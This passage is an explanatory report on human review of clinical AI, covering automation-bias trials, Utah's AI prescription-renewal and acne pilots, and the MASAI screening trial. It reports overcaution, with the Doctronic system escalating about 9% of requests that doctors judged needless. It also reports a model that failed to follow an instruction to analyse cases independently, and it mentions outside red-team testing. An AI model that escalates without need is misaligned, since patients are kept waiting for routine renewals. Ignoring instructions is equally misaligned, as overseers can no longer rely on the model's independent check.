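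The FDA gives two very similar examples with opposite results for criterion 4. Both systems search a database of clinical studies and rank approved treatments for a patient, one for cancer and the other for depression. Only the cancer system qualifies for the exemption. The depression system fails because it doesn't provide the full study reports, identify the studies that best match the patient, or show other considerations, such as the warnings on the drug's label. An assistant that showed only three titles and abstracts would fail for the same reason.

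Based on these examples and the FDA's general recommendations, the doctor should be able to see:

- what the assistant is for, including the users and patients it suits
- which facts it took from the patient's record, and whether any expected information was missing or unusable
- how it selected the three studies
- the full report of each study, with a short summary of its strength (number of patients, outcomes measured, randomisation and comparison group)
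- which studies most closely match this patient, and how they led to the recommendation
- the warnings and contraindications on the drug's label
- in plain language, how the developer built and validated the system, with what data and what results.

A developer can choose another approach if it still lets the doctor review the recommendation independently. The FDA also advises developers to put the most relevant information first and make further detail available, to avoid overloading the doctor.

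Its example assumes that the doctor has "sufficient time and training" to assess the studies. Reading the three reports at 20 minutes each would take an hour, four times the length of a 15-minute appointment. Most doctors would probably read the assistant's summaries instead and miss any mistakes in them. Even a doctor who read all three reports wouldn't learn of a fourth study that the search had missed.

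### What doctors catch

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, tested whether doctors who know about AI's weaknesses catch its mistakes. The 44 participants, all doctors in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional sources. Half the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

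Three doctors scored the participants' answers on diagnosis, supporting evidence and proposed next steps, without knowing which group each participant was in. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participating doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

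These averages include the three cases that the researchers did not alter. If the errors had no effect on those, the doctors' first choice was right in about 62% of the altered cases, which makes the doctors a useful but far from reliable check. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect recommendations reduced their accuracy to well below its unaided level.

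An older experiment produced larger effects. In Dratsch and colleagues (2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced readers did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when the suggestion was wrong.

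None of these figures is a good estimate of how often doctors miss errors in a clinic. Half the cases in the trial by Qazi and colleagues contained an error, so an attentive doctor could have become suspicious after the first two or three. Errors should be rarer in practice, and a doctor who has seen 50 correct answers has less reason to check the next one. Software developers who approve an AI agent's commands all day have a similar problem. But a doctor with a real patient can ask another question or order a test, and has much more reason to be careful than a volunteer reading a fictional case.

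The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work or if they viewed AI favourably. The task was not medical, but checking a citation also takes effort.

### When a doctor and an AI do worse than the AI alone

Even if doctors catch some errors, they may also reject correct advice. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions, while tasks that involved creating content showed gains. The combination tended to outperform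 both when people were more accurate than the AI, but it tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. A meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies, cited in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, found that human-AI teams outperformed both the person and the AI less often than the researchers expected.

In the cost rule, q would then be higher than p, so a hospital with a very accurate assistant may need to reserve review for the kinds of cases where doctors do better. But these results are averages over many kinds of tasks, and in most of them the doctors and the assistant had the same information. A doctor in a clinic can also examine the patient and knows things that aren't in the record.

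### Green's argument against oversight rules

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) argues that such policies can do harm. Green surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and compared them with the evidence on how well people do this. He concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies call for. A policy that relies on this oversight gives false reassurance. It lets an agency justify adopting a faulty system because an official can override it, and it shifts blame from the agency and the developer to that official.

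Green wrote about government, but his argument applies well to the fourth criterion. The FDA doesn't examine an exempt assistant before doctors use it, because doctors can examine its recommendations themselves. If doctors miss a large share of its errors, patients lose the FDA's review and rely on a safeguard that is weaker than it appears. A developer can also meet the criterion by publishing long study reports that almost nobody will read, and then point to those reports when a doctor follows bad advice.

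Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. He would also let the public review that justification before the agency goes ahead. He doesn't propose removing people from decisions.

Others attribute the poor results to badly designed review and expect better designs to catch more errors. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) offers some support. An earlier trial had found no significant benefit from giving doctors access to GPT-4. The new trial used the same written cases, but its GPT-4 was customised to compare its assessment with the doctor's, point out disagreements and criticise both. Doctors scored 82% to 85% with this system and 75% with conventional sources. The two trials recruited different doctors, though, and those in the second had more experience with AI.

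This reply is compatible with Green's proposal, since a better design still needs evidence that it works. The FDA could ask developers who claim the exemption for that evidence. The trial by Qazi and colleagues took 44 doctors and about eight weeks, which is a modest burden for a company selling to thousands of doctors. Utah's AI prescribing pilots, described in the next section, partly follow this approach by reducing doctors' review in stages.

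### Asking the doctor to decide first

In one proposed design, the doctor records an answer before seeing the AI's. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's results with the X-ray, and the rest saw them only after making a provisional diagnosis.

The radiologists who decided first agreed with the AI less often, both when it was wrong and when it was right. They rarely changed their provisional diagnosis, and when they disagreed with the AI, they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. In this experiment the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, and those who saw its results from the start did slightly better. Deciding first took no longer, which removes one common objection to it.

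Everett and colleagues made a similar comparison with 70 US doctors. The doctors averaged 85% when they saw the AI's answer first and 82% when they gave their own answer first, a difference that was not statistically significant. The doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps alone.

In the trial's doctor-first group, doctors pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The researchers had instructed the AI to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but it didn't do so reliably. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI hadn't seen them. A doctor who takes this agreement as confirmation is relying partly on their own opinion.

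*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) measured how a doctor's mistakes affect an AI's diagnoses. The researchers tested 21 configurations of eight AI models on 61 published cases, with and without a doctor's list of possible diagnoses that omitted the correct one. The misleading list made 14 of the 21 significantly less likely to include the correct diagnosis. The average drop was 5.4 percentage points, but GPT-4o's was 29.8 points and Gemini 3 Pro's was close to zero. Telling the AI that the doctor was uncertain restored the lost accuracy in the three models on which the researchers tried it. A simpler safeguard would be software that records the AI's answer before giving it the doctor's.

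When doctors decide before seeing the AI's advice, a hospital can see what the advice changes. In the doctor-first group, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose after the AI's advice in 52 cases and fell in 12. A hospital that records only final answers can't count these changes. The evidence doesn't show that deciding first makes doctors more accurate overall.

### Showing evidence and warnings

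Another idea is to show doctors the evidence before the AI's answer, so that they form their own view first. None of the trials above tests this change on its own. The closest test is *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), though its radiologists received the reasoning and the diagnosis together. In the study, 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 cases with no AI, with a plain diagnosis from GPT-4, with a ranked list of five diagnoses, or with step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis. The errors in the AI's output were GPT-4's real mistakes, not ones the researchers had added.

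Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps doctors identify the AI's errors, but some of their results conflict with this. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists followed it about 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 25% to 31% with the plain diagnosis. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases versus 75%). Among cases where the formats were equally right or wrong, the reasoning had no significant benefit.

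Radiologists followed wrong advice most often when it came as a ranked list, accepting a wrong first entry 63% to 80% of the time. Each format produced only four to seven wrong diagnoses, so these percentages are rough, but they raise a problem for the FDA because criterion 3 makes a ranked list the safer choice for a developer.

Other studies also suggest that explanations help little, and an explanation from the system that made a mistake often repeats it. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't eliminate the effect. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI suggestions helped less experienced doctors, but biased ones greatly reduced the benefit, and further reasoning from the AI didn't restore it.

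A warning from a different system avoids some of that problem. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, gave 72 doctors with training in AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case. Three AI models from different families supplied the ratings. Doctors who saw these warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

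That is about half of the 14 points by which flawed advice lowered doctors' performance in the 2025 trial, although the two trials used different models and different doctors. The warnings work only if the other models don't make the same mistake. Models that learned from the same literature might all give a green light to advice that a recent study has overturned.

### Inserting known errors

A hospital could test its own doctors with deliberate errors, as the trials did, by altering the recommendations in past cases. It should keep the errors out of live care, where a missed one could reach a patient. The trials didn't examine whether regular testing makes doctors more alert in their everyday work.

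The number of test cases limits how precisely a hospital can measure its doctors' catch rate. If doctors catch 30 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate is 60%, with a margin of about 14 percentage points either way. This result rules out a true rate of 90% but not 70%. In the earlier example, the assistant is wrong in 2% of cases and a review costs $15. At a 60% catch rate, review is then worth its cost when an error costs more than $1,250. The hospital would need to repeat the test when it changes the assistant or the way it displays sources, since either can change the catch rate.

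## AI prescriptions in Utah: reducing human review in stages

In January 2026 Utah announced that an AI system would decide whether to renew some patients' prescriptions, a decision that state law normally reserves for licensed clinicians. At first, a doctor checks every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. If the system does well, doctors will check renewals after they reach the pharmacy, and eventually they will check only a small sample.

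The company behind the system is Doctronic, which also sells video visits with doctors. It has permission from Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The legislature created the office in 2024, and the office can temporarily suspend specific rules so that companies can test AI products. The terms are in the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the office, the company and the state's licensing division signed in October 2025. The agreement runs for 12 months, and the office can extend it once by up to 12 more.

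The FDA's exemption for decision support covers software that advises doctors, so it wouldn't apply when the system renews prescriptions without one. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

### What the AI checks and when it must escalate

A patient proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. The software matches the name, reads the drug and dose, and looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a network with records of the medicines pharmacies have dispensed. The AI then asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and whether the patient has side effects, new symptoms, allergies or a recent illness. It also asks about other medicines and any blood tests that are due. It compares the answers with clinical guidelines and either renews the prescription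 for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the request to a doctor. It can't prescribe a new drug or change a dose.

The approved list has about 190 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It leaves out controlled substances, injections and short courses of antibiotics.

The AI must escalate a request to a doctor licensed in Utah when:

- Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule
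- the case falls outside the guidelines or is more complex than a preset limit allows
- pieces of information conflict
- the patient's condition suggests that the medicine may be causing a complication.

Patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists know which renewals to look at because Doctronic has to mark them as coming from an AI. But if the software can't read the label or match the patient's name, it only displays a message that it can't help and an email address for technical support. It abstains without escalating the case to a doctor, so a patient with a faded label and two pills left would have to find one some other way.

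### Three phases

For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every AI decision before the prescription goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews every decision afterward. From then on, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month, analyse the escalated cases every quarter and examine the whole system once a year.

Reports differ on whether the 250 counts patients or prescriptions. The signed agreement refers to the first 250 patients, with no separate count for each class of drug, and Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* also gives the figure as patients. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, citing a Politico story, described it as the first 250 prescriptions in each class.

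The difference is large because the approved list has at least nine classes of drugs. If 5% of patients took a blood thinner, doctors would have checked only 12 or 13 blood thinner prescriptions by the end of the first phase. In Politico's account, they would have checked 250 before the AI renewed one on its own.

The sources also conflict on the second phase. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a 10% sample, while the agreement requires a doctor to look at every decision. The signed agreement is the better guide unless the office amends it in writing.

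The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no minimum score. The Utah Department of Commerce promised the state's medical board in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that Doctronic would have to demonstrate "consistent safety" before leaving the first phase. Without a minimum score, officials can decide what counts as consistent after they have seen the results.

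### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and considered 69% of the escalations appropriate. For every 100 requests, this works out roughly as follows:

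| AI's decision | Reviewing doctor's opinion | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 65 |
| Renew | Wanted more information first | 6 or 7 |
| Escalate | Agreed | 19 |
| Escalate | Overcautious | 9 |

The six or seven renewals in the second row matter most for safety because in the later phases those prescriptions would go straight to the pharmacy. An overcautious escalation mainly takes up a doctor's time and makes the patient wait.

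A second doctor reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned and usually disagreed that more information was needed. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either doctor accepted it raises agreement from 91% to 97%. But this method can only raise the figure, because the second doctor didn't review the 65 renewals that the first had approved and might have questioned some of them. In slides for the medical board, the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* notes that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. Some of the 9% may therefore be ordinary disagreement between doctors, though this doesn't show which doctor was right.

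The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the company needs good results to reach the next phase. The state has since started an independent evaluation. Neither TechTarget nor Fierce Healthcare gives the number of cases, and Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The margin of error on the 91% would be about four percentage points for 250 requests and about nine for 50.

The disagreements appear to have been mild. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported that Doctronic had rated them on a published scale of medical risk and put the worst at "minor-to-moderate". Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers who tried to make the system misbehave found possible weaknesses, but the office concluded that the safeguards made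 harm to typical users unlikely.

These results are still more informative than the evidence Doctronic had before the pilot. Its application relied on a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Two of the company's founders co-wrote the study, which didn't test renewals. In the pilot, the AI and the first reviewing doctor agreed on about 85% of requests.

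Adam Oskowitz, one of those founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. This would help some of the nine patients whose requests the AI escalated unnecessarily, but it could also turn some of the 19 justified escalations into renewals. The 91% applies to the system before any such change, so doctors would need to review the newly approved kinds of request from the beginning. The state's office said it welcomed overcaution in a new system and wasn't in a hurry to reduce it.

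### What an escalated case should show the doctor

A doctor who receives one of the 28 escalated requests needs to know why the AI didn't renew the prescription. *Clinician's Veto*, a survey from June 2026, bases what the doctor should see on why the AI is uncertain. The options may be evenly matched, or the patient may be unlike those in the AI's training data.

Suppose a woman's blood pressure is under control, but her medicine has given her a mild cough. Renewing the prescription would be reasonable, and so would asking her doctor about another drug. The reviewer would want to see both options with the facts that favour each, including how much the cough bothers her. A recommendation would add little, since the AI has no strong grounds for choosing one over the other.

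Suppose a 24-year-old asks to renew donepezil, a drug for dementia. An AI trained mostly on older patients has little basis for any recommendation, and its stated confidence may also be wrong. The screen should show what is unusual about the request and direct the doctor to the original records. It should probably leave out the AI's recommendation, because doctors in the experiments above often followed wrong advice.

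Some of Utah's escalations fit neither description. The AI sometimes escalated because the patient needed new laboratory tests. In those cases, it is most useful to show the doctor which test is missing and when the patient last had it. The agreement requires Doctronic to log every decision for others to review, but doesn't specify what the doctor sees when a case arrives.

### The medical board's objection

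On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They had learned of the agreement only after the system was in use, and they argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient. A patient who keeps refilling without an assessment could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the board's chair, Alan Smith, gave the example of blood thinners, which are on the approved list but can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, supported the call for suspension, and the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards.

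The state refused the next day. Its officials pointed out that doctors were still approving every renewal, that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the AI had to assess each patient on every request. They also invited the board to examine the pilot's data, and the two sides later formed a joint working group.

The first of those points is a good reason not to stop the pilot during the first phase, but it doesn't address the board's objection to what happens afterward. The board's position also has a downside, because a patient who can't get an appointment may stop taking the medicine. The state cites an estimate that links missed medication to 125,000 US deaths a year, but most of those deaths have nothing to do with renewals. Doctronic's other founder, Matt Pavelle, attributes about 30% of missed medication to difficulty in getting a prescription,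 which includes being unable to afford it.

### Should the AI have to see the patient's health record?

The board's concern is strongest when it comes to missing patient information. Surescripts shows which medicines a patient has received, but it doesn't reliably show test results, new diagnoses or hospital letters. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered three options in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The first would require Doctronic to obtain each patient's health record or give the patient a free video appointment before the AI renewed anything. The second would require Doctronic to recommend one of these and write down the reason if the patient declined. The third would leave the rules unchanged.

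The office chose the second option, arguing that many ordinary renewals take place without a full record. A doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests after a brief look, and Utah already lets pharmacists give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the amount last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so a strict rule could exclude some of the people the pilot is supposed to help.

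The office acknowledges in the memorandum that this comparison has a weakness, because pharmacists may know the patient and emergency doctors can examine them, while the AI converses by text. It also accepts that past records matter most in the care of long-term conditions, which is the care Doctronic provides.

The office's other, less convincing main argument is that records would add little safety because the approved list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes metformin for diabetes and several statins for cholesterol, and the office explains in the same memorandum that kidney tests are relevant to metformin and liver tests to statins.

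The five-month results can't settle the question either, because the reviewers judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgets to mention a recent hospital stay, the AI and the doctor may both approve the renewal, and that will count as agreement. For patients who do share their records, Doctronic could run each request with and without the record and count how many decisions change. Patients who agree to share may differ from those who don't, but even a few hundred comparisons would show whether the record often matters.

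The office proposed stricter rules for some drugs. It proposed removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, from the list. For three drugs that prevent blood clots, the AI would ask about signs of bleeding, new painkillers and planned operations, and a "yes" to any question would send the case to a doctor. The patient would also have to see a doctor after about 90 days and have current test results on file. These triggers work better than a general instruction to escalate complex cases, because a doctor gets involved on a fixed date even if the patient reports no problems.

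### Who is responsible, and how far the pilots may spread

Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) summarises problems that Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, raised in a March 2026 article in JAMA Health Forum. There was little evidence about the system before it went live, and she found no plans for an independent evaluation or for publishing the company's own results. Patients could lose a useful check-up, because doctors use an expiring prescription as a reason to see them. Doctronic's terms of service also disclaimed liability for the system.

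Those terms stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". They also capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Becker's Hospital Review reported that a renewal cost $4, so for most patients the cap would have been $200. But the agreement with the state makes Doctronic fully responsible for operating the system and leaves injured patients free to sue. It also requires the company to cover any claims against the office and the licensing division.

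In the May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy objected that Doctronic was exercising the kind of clinical judgment that exposes a doctor to malpractice claims. It proposed deleting the malpractice disclaimer and lifting the cap for renewals. Its later slides for the board list updated liability terms among the improvements to the pilot. Doctronic also has malpractice insurance for the AI. But Mello said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts hadn't worked out whether a company in this position has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription. The section on mock jurors below covers liability more broadly.

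The licensing division also agreed not to discipline a clinician who is only the named prescriber on a renewal, relies on the AI and has no direct contact with the patient. Cigna's doctors similarly put their names to decisions without opening patients' files, but Utah openly acknowledges that a clinician's name on a renewal doesn't mean a person made the decision.

Mello also warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes major changes to an accepted system without the scrutiny the system first received. Doctronic's idea of retuning the AI would be an example if nobody repeated the first phase. The company also hopes to add injectable drugs later. The state has responded to some of Mello's criticisms by publishing results and starting the outside evaluation, and she now appears on its list of healthcare AI advisers. The same slides include a request for the medical board to help assess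 about 40 proposals for new pilots.

### Acne treatment and the other October pilots

Utah moved from renewals to first prescriptions in October 2026, when the startup Nolla Health began using AI to diagnose and treat mild to moderate acne in adults. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), patients scan their faces with an app and enter their medical history, and the AI scores the acne, chooses from eight creams and gels, and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. The pilot excludes pills and severe acne. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports that, for safety, it also excludes patients who are pregnant or have weakened immune systems.

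| | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor reviews every case first | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Doctor reviews every case afterward | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly |
| Doctor reviews a monthly sample | 5% to 10% | At least 10% |

In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser put the second stage at about 500 patients, but HealthDay and Cybernews both report 400.

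The state seems to have learned from the dispute over Doctronic. Nolla met the medical board before the launch, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. Nolla must also report any harm to a patient within 24 hours. Two other companies have approval for pilots. August AI would renew prescriptions for people with long-term conditions, much as Doctronic does, and Expect Fitness would offer virtual pelvic floor therapy. Both need written permission from regulators before reducing human oversight.

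The expansion Mello feared is happening partly through these separate approvals, which at least let officials refuse. Nolla's adviser would like to treat patients from age 13, and the company is exploring birth control. A good record with acne cream would provide very little evidence about either.

### What 100 or 250 cases can prove

If doctors review 250 cases and find no serious error, the true error rate could still be above zero, because a rare error may not turn up in a small sample. If serious errors occur at rate r, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives the highest rate still reasonably compatible with finding no serious errors, which is approximately 3/n.

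| Cases with no serious error found | Highest plausible true rate |
|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla's first stage) | 3% |
| 250 (Doctronic's first phase) | 1.2% |
| 500 (Nolla's first two stages) | 0.6% |
| 1,250 (Doctronic's first two phases) | 0.24% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A rate of 1.2% would mean 120 serious errors in 10,000 renewals. The true rate may be lower, but 250 clean cases can't rule out 1.2%.

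The calculation also assumes that the reviewers notice every serious error. If they catch 60%, the limit after 250 cases rises from 1.2% to 2%. The limit is much higher for less common types of drug. Twelve blood thinner renewals with no serious errors found are compatible with a serious error rate as high as 22%, so it matters whether the agreement counts patients or prescriptions in each class.

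Whether a limit is acceptable depends on how much harm an error could do. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bad acne prescription costs a patient $100 and a dangerous blood thinner renewal costs $20,000. Even at the 3% limit, errors would cost an average of $3 per acne patient, less than the $15 for a review in the earlier example. At the 1.2% limit, they would cost an average of $240 per blood thinner patient. So a shorter first stage is reasonable for acne cream.

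Agreement rates are also unreliable in small samples. Cybernews reports that Nolla must tell the state how often its AI agrees with the reviewing physicians. If the state required 95% agreement to leave a first stage of 100 patients, a system whose true agreement rate was 93% would still pass about 29% of the time. Nolla's own figure of more than 96%, reported in NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*, comes from internal tests and would need confirming in the pilot. The method of counting can matter even more. Doctronic would fail a 95% condition if only the first doctor's opinion counted (91%) but pass if either doctor's approval were enough (97%), so the state should choose the method before it sees the data.

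Once the full reviews end, reviewers have to catch any new problems through the monthly sample. If a system made 1,000 renewals a month and five were seriously wrong, a 10% sample would contain none of the five in about 59% of months. If a software update raised the number of serious errors to 30, the sample would almost certainly include at least one, but by then most of the 30 patients could have the wrong medicine. A percentage is also a poor way to set the sample size, since 10% of 50 renewals is only five cases.

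The state could get more from the same number of reviews by setting a monthly minimum and choosing more of them from prescriptions for the drugs that can do the most harm. It could also return to prior review whenever a company adds a drug or changes how readily its AI approves requests, because the earlier cases show only how the old version behaved.

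## Breast screening: an AI score decides how many doctors look

Utah's pilot programs evaluate the AI mainly by how often doctors agree with it. Breast screening allows a better test, because researchers can later find out which women had cancer. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The trial is strong evidence that a score can be used to set how much human review a case gets, although the system retrieves no documents and so isn't an evidence assistant.

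### How the trial worked

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram. In Norway's programme, 23% of the cancers found at screening were marked by only one of the two readers, according to *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms*. But the great majority of women screened don't have cancer, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

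MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) enrolled women at four sites in southwest Sweden from April 2021 to December 2022. Software assigned each woman at random to one of two groups after her mammogram. In the control group, two radiologists read the images without AI. In the other group, a commercial system called Transpara first scored the images from 1 to 10:

- For scores of 1 to 9, one radiologist read the images.
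- For a score of 10, two radiologists read them, and the second could see the first one's assessment.
- The system flagged roughly the top 1%. Readers had instructions to recall these women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.
- If the software failed to produce a score, as it did for 342 women, two radiologists read the images as usual.

A software failure therefore led to more human review, unlike in Utah's renewal pilot. Readers could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas, and readers displayed these marks after their own first look. The AI never recalled or cleared a woman by itself, and readers in both groups could refer difficult cases to a meeting of two radiologists.

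### What it found

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results, including interval cancers. Interval cancers are those that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

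| | One or two readers, with AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers per woman screened, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms.

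The interval cancer rate was the trial's main outcome, and the researchers aimed to show that AI support would raise it by no more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI support, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI support therefore met the target, but the trial doesn't show that it reduces interval cancers.

The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Unless chance explains the difference, most of the other 65 or so would have been found at a later screening or never caused harm. Finding a cancer early can help a woman, but she is only harmed by treatment she never needed. Most of the additional cancers were small and invasive. Low-grade in situ cancers, which haven't spread into surrounding tissue and are the most likely to be overtreated, did not increase. If the AI is mainly finding cancers earlier, the next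 screening round should find fewer, and researchers will have to follow these women to check.

The same problem affects sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening found, which was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Finding a harmless cancer at screening raises sensitivity.

### Why this is strong evidence, and for what

Random assignment made the two groups alike in age and screening history, so differences in their results are hard to explain by differences between the women. The researchers could also check results against biopsies and a cancer registry. A missed cancer is usually discovered eventually, unlike a lender's mistaken refusal of a loan.

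Every case also involved the same task of reading a mammogram and deciding whether to recall the woman. An error rate measured on 50,000 mammograms is therefore a reasonable guide to the next thousand from the same clinics. A past error rate would be a poor guide to the next answer from an assistant that is asked about drug doses and then about a contract.

The trial supports replacing the second reader with an AI score for most women. It doesn't show that AI can clear low-risk images alone, because a radiologist read every image.

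MASAI also tested several changes at once. The routing explains the reduced workload, but readers may have found the extra cancers because of the AI's marks on the images or because they looked harder when they saw a high score. No group had two readers for every image plus the AI's marks, so the trial can't separate these effects. A hospital that copied only the routing might save time without finding the extra cancers.

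A meta-analysis by Roy, Sossavi and Molière, *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, found that routing scans by AI score consistently halved radiologists' workload without reducing cancer detection. Using AI as the second reader instead might only move work to the radiologists who settle disagreements.

### A risk score is not a confidence score

A risk score estimates how likely the woman is to have cancer, while confidence estimates how likely the system's answer is to be right. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, gives figures by risk score for the first 80,000 women in MASAI, which show how much the two can differ.

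Outside the flagged top 1%, 2,385 women in the AI group had a score of 10, and readers found cancer in 72 of them. If the AI had answered "no cancer" for all of them, it would have been right about 97% of the time. A hospital that reviewed only answers with less than 90% confidence would have skipped these women and missed the 72 cancers. Routing by risk gives them two readers because, as in the cost rule, a small chance of a very harmful error can justify a review.

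At the other extreme, even if an AI puts the chance of cancer at 98%, the woman still needs a doctor before anyone operates. The risk score may also be unreliable. An image from an unfamiliar scanner could get a score of 2 without any sign that the AI had little basis for it.

Routing by confidence suits tasks where software can safely settle both clear positives and clear negatives. *Artificial intelligence for early detection of renal cancer in computed tomography* describes a system for Barrett's oesophagus, a precancerous condition of the gullet. The system classifies clear cases itself and sends indeterminate ones to a pathologist, which cuts pathologists' workload by an estimated 57% with no loss of accuracy.

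### CoDoC: learning which scores to hand over

MASAI's researchers fixed the routing rule in advance. In 2023 a team at Google published a way to learn one from past cases, called CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow). The method, from Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, works as follows:

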